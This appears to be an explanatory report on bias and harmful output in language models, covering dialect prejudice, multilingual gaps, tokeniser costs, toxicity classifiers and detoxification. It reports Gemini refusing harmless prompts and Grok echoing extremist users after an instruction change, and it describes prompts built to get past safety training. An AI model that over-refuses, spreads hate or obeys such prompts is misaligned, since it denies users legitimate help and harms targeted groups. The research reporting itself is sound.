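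Shieh and colleagues report that some groups were hundreds or even thousands of times more likely to appear in the weaker role. These ratios are less solid than the counts because they depend on very small denominators. The name Ahmed, for example, appeared 134 times as a struggling student and never as a star, which gives no finite ratio without a statistical adjustment. First names are also an imperfect guide to race, and matching the population is only one possible target for workplace stories.

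The models are also three years old, and a result from Zheng and colleagues, in which most chief executives were female, suggests that skew can change direction. However, that result concerned gender, not ethnicity.

### Countries that rarely come up

Models can also leave out places. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) measured this by giving ten models phrases such as "I live in" and recording the probability that each model assigned to each of 127 countries, without sampling any text. They used 955 variations to avoid depending on one wording.

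The target was each country's share of the world's English speakers, because the models had learned mainly from English text. A country counted as erased if the model's probability for it was less than a third of its target share. By that rule, the group in the invented engineers example would count as erased when measured against the population or equal shares, but not against the workforce.

To measure how much erasure there was overall, they summed over the erased countries:

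erasure = Σ p(target) × log(p(target)/p(model))

The logarithm grows with the shortfall, and multiplying by the target share gives more weight to countries with many speakers. In the engineer example, the group would contribute 0.12 × log 4, or 0.17, when measured against the population.

GPT-2, a 2019 model, assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. All ten models tested gave Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda far too low a probability for their number of English speakers. No model did this for 105 of the 127 countries studied.

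The likely cause was the training data. For GPT-NeoX, erasure was 0.46 when measured against English speakers but only 0.08 when measured against how often the training data mentioned each country. The training data also scored 0.46 against English speakers, so the model had roughly copied the data's imbalance. Larger models did no better. Schwöbel and colleagues call the link between the training data and the model's output a strong correlation rather than proof of cause. They also note that software that favours likely words would make rarely mentioned countries even rarer.

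The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 to reduce the erasure score directly. Erasure fell sharply, including for prompts with pronouns left out of training, but less for prompts with new verbs. The model became about 5% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. This is decent evidence that developers can correct a skew with little loss in text prediction once they have specified a target, at least for a narrow question and a small model.

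The choice of target is debatable. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that the measure relies on statistics about where English speakers live, and that the study mentions colonialism as a context for erasure without explaining how it bears on the measurement. Models that neglect populous countries with few English speakers would score worse against a target based on total population. The English-speaker figures are also often self-reported and are missing for much of central Africa.

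### Gemini and equal shares

A target can go badly wrong when a product applies it to every request, as Google found in February 2024 with the image generator it had just added to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and by apparent refusals to show white people. Google stopped the feature from generating people about three weeks after launch.

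Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see such a range. However, Google failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

The target mix of ethnic groups has to depend on the prompt. The football players are the strongest case for something like equal shares, because the prompt names no country or period and no census obviously applies. But a user who asks for a white veterinarian should get one every time, and a picture of German soldiers in 1943 should reflect who served in that army. Equal shares can't be the right target for all three requests, and neither can population shares, since today's population is no guide to the makeup of a Viking crew.

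This counts against a uniform rule, not against equal shares for open requests. Raghavan says Google aimed for a range, but he doesn't say it aimed for exactly equal shares.

Google was pursuing both kinds of bias mitigation at once, since it had also tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit pictures. Over time the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan lists this as a separate mistake and doesn't say which of the two aims caused it.

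### Less text and more tokens

For someone who writes to a chatbot in Assamese or Yoruba, the quality of the answers may matter more than the ethnic mix of the characters in them. Chatbots usually perform worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets for training.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate texts through a sequence of languages and back. A judge then scores the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, fell from 79.0 to 27.8.

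Dialects can be scarce in training data too. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), partly because data filters remove it.

Scarce text also makes a language more expensive to use. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers commonly build a tokeniser by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common English words quickly become single tokens, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several. Companies usually charge by the token, so the same content costs more in that language, and less of it fits in the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can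 take in at once.

*Inherited Weights* (2026) measures the extra cost with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because every translation has the same content:

premium = tokens in the language / tokens in English

At a premium of 4.5, a bill of $10 would rise to $45, and a document that fills a fifth of the context window in English would fill nine-tenths of it in the other language.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a higher premium for Bengali with the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral than with GPT-4o, where it is 1.56. Learners who run an open model offline to avoid paying OpenAI therefore get longer sequences and less usable context in Bengali. Older figures were worse. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Petrov and colleagues that some low-resource languages needed up to 15 times more tokens than English.

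An unfamiliar alphabet isn't the only problem. Yoruba uses Latin letters, but had the highest GPT-4o premium of the languages in the Bengali comparison. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per word for several tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | English | French | Yoruba | Yoruba ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cl100k (2023) | 1.23 | 1.71 | 3.14 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI o200k (2024) | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.26 | 1.9 |
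| Llama 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 2.89 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.64 | 2.2 |
| BLOOM | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.69 | 1.4 |

Newer tokenisers from OpenAI and from Meta, which makes Llama, split Yoruba text into fewer tokens than their older ones did. The result for BLOOM, a model built to be multilingual, suggests that much of the remaining difference comes from design choices rather than from Yoruba itself. These figures don't account for differences in how many words each language needs to say the same thing.

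*The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) describes a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. The extra tokens may not have caused the errors, since a language with little training text would tend to have both problems. According to Petrov and colleagues, charging by the character rather than the token would still leave prices unequal across languages.

### Which gaps have narrowed

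A smaller gap between English and other languages can mean that a model is weak in English too, so it isn't always a sign of progress. On one test, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family did 2.7 percentage points worse in other languages than in English, and the largest did 6.4 points worse. The smallest model did poorly in every language, which left little room for a gap.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose a measure that allows for this. They ask each question ten times in English and ten times in each other language, then fit a line through the results:

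success rate in other languages = m × success rate in English

The slope m would be 1 if English ability carried over perfectly to other languages. At m = 0.75, a model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time in English should answer it correctly 60% of the time in another language. The slope was 0.58 for the smaller Gemma model and 0.77 for the larger one, so the larger model transferred more of its English ability.

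Across 20 models, the gap has nearly closed on two popular tests. On school mathematics in ten non-English languages, including Swahili and Telugu, the median slope rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones. It rose from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice questions that require knowledge and reasoning in 28 non-English languages. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the test questions, which Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge would inflate these figures.

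Bajpai and colleagues found no such progress on a third test, ECLeKTic, which asks about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Its starting point is the article's language rather than English. The average slope was 0.79 when the question used the same script as the article and 0.62 when it didn't. A model may learn a fact from a French page and still fail to produce it when asked in Hindi. The researchers consider this gap less important in practice, because a chatbot can search the web.

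A model that can search still depends on whichever languages have the most pages. Suppose someone asks in Swahili how a tenant can challenge an eviction, and most of the relevant text available to the model is American. The answer could be in fluent Swahili but describe American law. Over thousands of questions, such answers would greatly overrepresent one country's viewpoint, so the problem would be output skew as well as a service gap. ECLeKTic tests only whether a fact carries over between languages, so it can't measure how common such answers are.

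Gaps between languages are larger on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The Meta researchers machine-translated the tasks into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Hindi, Mandarin, Japanese, Turkish and Indonesian. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts.

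| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds makes Claude look more reliable than it is. Its language gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed, so people who don't use English get a less dependable assistant even on tasks it can do.

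Caciolai and colleagues reviewed Claude's failures and attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to mistakes by the automatic grader. The model would then account for roughly eight of the 14 points on a single attempt. Linguists who read the transcripts found that agents working in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian sometimes acted on too many items, because these languages often don't mark the difference between "the event" and "events".

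The agents generally performed worst in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin, and also reached the context limit most often in these languages. With the standard context window, the open-weight agents exceeded the limit in up to 44% of attempts in Hindi and 34% in Japanese, and the researchers had to rerun these attempts with a larger window. GPT-5.4 also made 41% more tool calls in Hindi than in English, which adds to the cost.

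Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't close as models get bigger. In a comparison of four Qwen 3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points for the weakest to 12.7 for the strongest, which scored 31.6% in English, 10.0% in Japanese and 9.2% in Hindi. But Bajpai and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison. As a proportion of the English score, the average for the other languages rose from about 55% to 60%, so by that measure the gap narrowed slightly.

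All ten of those languages have tens of millions of speakers. *M-GATE* (2026) covers languages with far fewer speakers, using a translation test scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5 is from 2025 and the other three models are from 2026.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Assamese | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
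| Dzongkha | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

OpenAI's newer model made large gains in Tigrinya, Dzongkha and Quechua and none in Kinyarwanda. Maltese, an official language of the European Union with fewer speakers than most of the others, scored highest with every model, so the number of speakers does not determine the score. These figures exclude any gap that safety training adds by making a model refuse more often in some languages.

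### Judging people by their dialect

A language model can understand a dialect well and still judge its users more negatively. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave models either a tweet in African American English (AAE), such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or a version in Standardized American English that began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race in the prompts, they compared how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

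Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4, partly with 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The words the models linked to African American English (AAE) resembled the stereotypes Americans reported about Black people in a 1933 survey, and were more negative on average. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant".

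The models' decisions also differed by dialect. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the AAE writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. These rates show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on one tweet.

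This is a failed swap test rather than output skew. Checking for harmful output with a toxicity classifier wouldn't catch it, because the word "convicted" isn't toxic in itself.

Training on human feedback made language models' open statements about African Americans more favourable but did not clearly reduce their hidden prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which had been through such training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of descriptions of African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For writers of African American English (AAE), it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between open and hidden attitudes therefore grew because the open ones improved. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice than smaller ones, even though they were better at processing AAE.

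Rewriting a tweet in another dialect changes many words, so Yang and colleagues' warning about paraphrases applies here. Hofmann and colleagues addressed it by testing Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the results. Individual features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to", also triggered the stereotypes on their own.

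The effect also appears in some later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model to rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated standard English more favourably on nearly every trait, but the differences were mostly small to moderate. The largest were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. These ratings partly judge the writing, so they are weaker evidence of prejudice against the writer than a rating for laziness would be.

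Showing both versions together made the differences larger, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters when a model compares people directly, such as when ranking job applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more positive when race was explicit. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's prompts asked about African Americans, while Kondapally's labelled a tweet as written in a particular dialect. A model could have learned to describe the group positively and still be biased against the dialect.

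They also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

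## Preventing hateful and illegal output

Harmful output is a different problem from skew across groups because the text itself does the damage. A skewed model can judge writers of African American English guilty more often than writers of standard English without using any offensive language.

### Rude, hateful and illegal text

Toxicity, hate speech and illegality overlap, but a text can have any one of them without the others.

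Toxicity is mostly about tone. Researchers have often measured it with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. According to *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a language model, Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unpleasant enough to make them leave a conversation. For example, "That's a bloody brilliant idea" might score as slightly toxic, although it attacks nobody.

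*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) defines hate speech as content that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity, such as ethnicity, religion or disability. A polite essay arguing that one ethnic group should never hold public office is therefore hate speech, but a filter for rude language could easily miss it.

Whether a chatbot's answer is illegal can depend on the country, whatever duties the law puts on the developer. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany, but the US Constitution generally protects it as free speech. Some tests now account for such differences. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) describes a benchmark called ML-Bench that tests models in 14 languages against policies based on regional regulations.

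People within one country also disagree about what counts as hate. Researchers measure agreement between labellers on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Onuoha and colleagues report a score of 0.75 for one set of Hausa tweets, but Kenyan fact-checkers who sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech reached only 0.13. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these categories, which came from a project comparing several countries, didn't match the distinctions the labellers made.

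### A low rate for every group

Equality between groups is the wrong goal for harmful output. Let h(G) be the share of a model's texts about group G that insult the group. Group fairness would require, for every pair of groups,

|h(G) − h(G′)| ≤ ε

Preventing harmful output requires, for every group,

h(G) ≤ δ

where δ is a small limit. A model could satisfy the first condition perfectly and fail the second badly.

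A model can have zero output skew and still produce hateful text. Suppose it mentions every ethnic group exactly as often as the target distribution specifies, but 30% of its texts about each group are insulting. The insult rates are equal, but nobody would want to use the model. Conversely, a model that never mentions a particular minority would pass any test for hateful text about that group, even though it erases the group from its output.

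The two thought experiments show that neither aim implies the other, but not that the aims conflict. A third model could mention every group at its target share and insult none of them. Under Chouldechova's formula, some fairness definitions for classifiers conflict, but no such formula connects output skew with harmful output. If the aims conflict in practice, the cause must be in the data or in developers' methods, and only experiments can reveal it.

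A badly chosen measure can hide such a conflict. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, of which 120 mention a minority and six insult it. After the developer retrains the model, only 20 stories mention the minority and one insults it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that mention the minority | 120 | 20 |
| Stories that insult it | 6 | 1 |
| Insults as a share of all stories | 0.6% | 0.1% |
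| Insults as a share of stories that mention it | 5% | 5% |

The share of harmful stories has fallen by five-sixths. But the stories that mention the minority are just as likely as before to contain insults against it, and most of the group's characters have disappeared.

### How developers suppress harmful output

Developers usually combine several methods, starting with the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text, which it filtered for quality and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes using safety classifiers to keep out or reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors.

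Detoxification changes a model or its sampling so that the model writes less text that a toxicity classifier would flag. A developer can continue training the model on text that the classifier does not flag. Alternatively, while the model writes, a second program can lower the probability of words that are likely to lead to toxic text. If a slur has a 10% chance of being the next word and the program divides its weight by 100, its chance falls to about 0.1%. Both methods are limited by how well the classifier identifies toxic text.

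Safety training sometimes teaches a model to respond safely to a harmful request instead of refusing it. In its recent tests, OpenAI measures the "safe completion rate", the share of responses that don't violate its policies. If someone asks for a racist joke about a doctor, the model could pass by offering a joke about hospital food.

The software around the model can provide further protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Separate classifiers can also check the user's messages and the model's answers. OpenAI uses such checks during spoken conversations with its GPT-Live-1 models, and the system can steer or interrupt an answer that looks unsafe. All of these methods can also block harmless text.

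A change to a system prompt can also undo much of this work. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed an update to the bot's instructions rather than the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, the updated instructions had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, and it had echoed extremist users.

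Testing the model without those instructions would probably have missed the problem. A working check on outputs should have caught posts this blatant, whatever caused them. The same week, a Turkish court ordered a block on other Grok posts for insulting President Erdoğan, which is a crime in Turkey but not in the United States.

### Measuring the rate

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early standard test, is a set of 100,000 prompts made by splitting sentences in two. A model is given the first part of a sentence, and Perspective scores its continuation for toxicity. The paper also examined two large collections of web pages, including the data used to train GPT-2, to find where the models had learned toxic text.

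*GLaM* reports that, on this test, the toxicity of its model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts, much as Grok later took on the tone of the posts it answered. The paper also considers even one toxic suggestion in 100 a serious problem for an application. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would give 10,000 toxic ones.

The measured rate of harmful output depends heavily on the task. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks on five older models, then asked the models to summarise the same inputs instead of responding to them directly. On two of the benchmarks, summarising led all five models to produce more text that the classifiers flagged as harmful. For every response that went from harmful to harmless, at least five went the other way. Some of these flags may be unfair,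 since an accurate summary of a hateful text has to convey what it says.

Gugg and colleagues also rewrote the inputs to fit other subjects, such as finance or chemical engineering, while trying to keep their meaning. Perspective then flagged fewer of the models' continuations as toxic. A toxicity rate therefore depends partly on the classifier and the wording of the test.

Developers have since moved to tests based on conversations with chatbots. When models began to get nearly perfect scores on OpenAI's standard safety test, the company introduced a harder one. It has several languages and long exchanges, and OpenAI uses other language models to grade the answers. These are the shares of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies:

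| Model | Hate | Extremism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | 96.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 98.2% | 90.6% |

OpenAI built the test around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and ran it without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT users, so these figures don't mean that 2% or 3% of ordinary answers are hateful. The differences between models may not mean much either. The scores for hate would fit a test with as few as 57 conversations, in which Sol failed one and Luna two. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between either model and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on hate or extremism.

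According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across the company's safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Anthropic's results are not directly comparable, because its tests use its own prompts and cover its whole usage policy rather than hate alone. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in an English-only test, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violated the policy and harmfully to about one in 80. Newer models don't always do better. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

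These averages do not show whom the remaining harmful answers attack. OpenAI has merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one because they overlapped. A model could score 98% on such a test while most of its failures involve requests about a single group.

### Which groups the refusals protect

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 43,961 prompts that asked for hateful content about 16 groups. The prompts covered 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, with about 2,000 for each group in each language. Another language model, Qwen-3-235B, generated prompts designed to get past safety training, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and agreed with human judges on about 90% of a sample.

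The defence rate is the share of prompts for which the model did not produce the hateful content. Within a single model, it varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the group targeted. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average defence rate was above or below the overall average for that language.

| Target of the request | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
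| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order was similar in both languages, but the differences were generally smaller in Portuguese. In English, the models also protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on groups that are prominent in American public debate. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' training data.

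The prompts may explain part of the gap. Brito and colleagues started from a separate sample of hateful texts for each group, rather than changing only the group's name in otherwise identical prompts. If the texts about disabled people were subtler on average, models would have failed on them more often even if they protected every group equally well.

Two of the models show why equal defence rates across groups are a poor goal. Qwen-3 1.7B had an average defence rate of 2% in English, with a standard deviation across groups of only 0.4 percentage points. The much larger Qwen-3 32B averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. It resisted 31% of the prompts about Black people, but only 7% of those about people with mental disabilities and 8% about people with physical disabilities.

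The small model performed more equally across groups than the large model, but even the groups that the large model served badly did better than the small model's average. Brito and colleagues call the small model's result "artificial parity".

They also argue that larger models tend to widen the gap between groups. The Qwen comparison is weak support for this, because a model that fails almost every time must fail at nearly the same rate for every group. Llama-3.2-1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, is a better comparison. It averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so it protected people more than twice as often as the larger Qwen model, with about the same spread.

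Extra training can protect groups that the training examples leave out. Brito and colleagues trained the Llama model on pairs of answers, rewarding refusals over its own hateful responses, and left out every example about Native Americans. The model's defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%. However, the researchers included no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, and they couldn't check whether Llama had simply learned to refuse more of everything.

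### Languages that safety data leaves out

Safety training and testing need examples of harmful text, but many languages have few. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets containing Hausa, Swahili or French. For each kind of harm, they checked whether any of the Hausa, Swahili or French text was originally written in that language by people.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
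| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

Hate speech is among the best-covered harms, but there is less data than there appears to be. Four of the Swahili datasets reuse the same pool of tweets, so good results on two of them aren't independent evidence. A Hausa dataset of 17,150 labelled tweets was advertised but never released. None of the datasets includes Hausa written in Ajami, the Arabic-based script some people use for it.

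Translation can also lower the quality of the data. One project used the same process to translate safety policies into Swahili and Hausa, and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policies scored 93 and the Hausa policies scored 66, but the project released both.

A lack of data doesn't prove that models behave worse, and the direct evidence on Hausa is limited. In one test that Onuoha and colleagues cite, the refusal rate for harmful requests was about 90% in English and about 40% in Hausa. But the test used only 14 prompts per language, and they concerned violence against individuals rather than hate.

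In one 2023 test, a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of hostile Swahili prompts. By 2026, commercial models had largely stopped doing this for single requests, but in longer conversations in low-resource languages, they still gave harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

Adding a language to a model can weaken its safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues' review of 50 studies describes an experiment in which further training on new languages had this effect even though the added text was harmless. A developer who tries to narrow the gap in service between languages could therefore increase harmful output, unless they repeat the safety training afterwards.

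One possible reason for weak protection is that a model doesn't register a harmful request in another language in the way it does in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this by looking at models' internal activity, which they recorded as long lists of numbers, or vectors. They subtracted the average vector for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones, to get a "refusal direction", r(English). They then did the same for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi and calculated

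signal retained = r(English) · r(other language) / r(English) · r(English)

The dot denotes the dot product, which measures how far two vectors point in the same direction. The result is 100% if harmful prompts in the other language move the model's activity as far along the English direction as English prompts do, and 0% if they don't move it along that direction at all. Across three models and four languages, 11 of the 12 results were below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili on a Llama model, at 27%.

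This measurement covers a model's internal activity, not the text it produces. The models tested were also fairly small, with seven or eight billion parameters. A model that is very weak in Twi would show little signal for a harmful prompt in that language, but it might also be unable to write a convincing harmful answer.

The classifiers that check inputs and outputs also work less well in some languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems in 11 languages on hateful texts and similar but harmless ones. A native speaker told the two apart better than the system in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

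Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system handles worst can look like the one it treats most fairly if developers report only false positives. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless comments and 5% of hateful ones in Arabic, but 10% and 80% in English. It would seem to treat Arabic speakers better because it flags fewer of their harmless comments, but it would also miss 95% of the hateful comments in Arabic.

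## How detoxification affects minority dialects

If a toxicity classifier misclassifies a dialect as abuse, using it to detoxify a language model will make the model avoid that dialect. Researchers have documented this for African American English (AAE) and for words that name minorities, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

### How harmless text comes to look toxic

To build a toxicity classifier, a developer collects online comments, pays people to mark the toxic ones, and trains a program to predict their answers from the words. These annotators usually see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. Someone who doesn't know African American English (AAE) can mistake a friendly phrase for an insult, and after enough of these mistakes the program treats features of AAE as evidence of toxicity. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective,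 Google's toxicity classifier, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, at 95%.

They then examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In one, of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on this collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for English typical of white Americans. It also wrongly labelled 7.9% of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

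A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). The false positive rates probably also understate the problem, since a flag counts as correct whenever the annotators made the same mistake.

To find out whether the annotators were at fault, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Workers given no information about dialect said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew about the author. Sabadin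 and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

A classifier can also go wrong when every label is right. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied one trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the test data, then

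P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

More than half of the comments with the word really were toxic, because people who attack gay people use it and few harmless comments in the collection contained it.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly. They tested the result on made-up sentences that combined 51 identity terms with harmless and hateful phrases. Differences between the terms' false positive rates shrank by 29%, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

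### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether these errors carry over to a language model. They took GPT-2 medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, and detoxified it in four ways, all based on the same public collection of labelled comments:

- DAPT continues the model's training on harmless comments, so that it forgets toxic language.
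- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's next-word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on harmless text.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

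N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If detoxification doubles the perplexity, the geometric mean of the token probabilities halves.

The detoxification method PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that named minorities. DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all raised perplexity more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Filtering acts only on finished text, so it leaves perplexity unchanged.

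Stronger detoxification greatly widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on AAE and on white-aligned English. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE. Under strong detoxification, it was almost 400 times as high.

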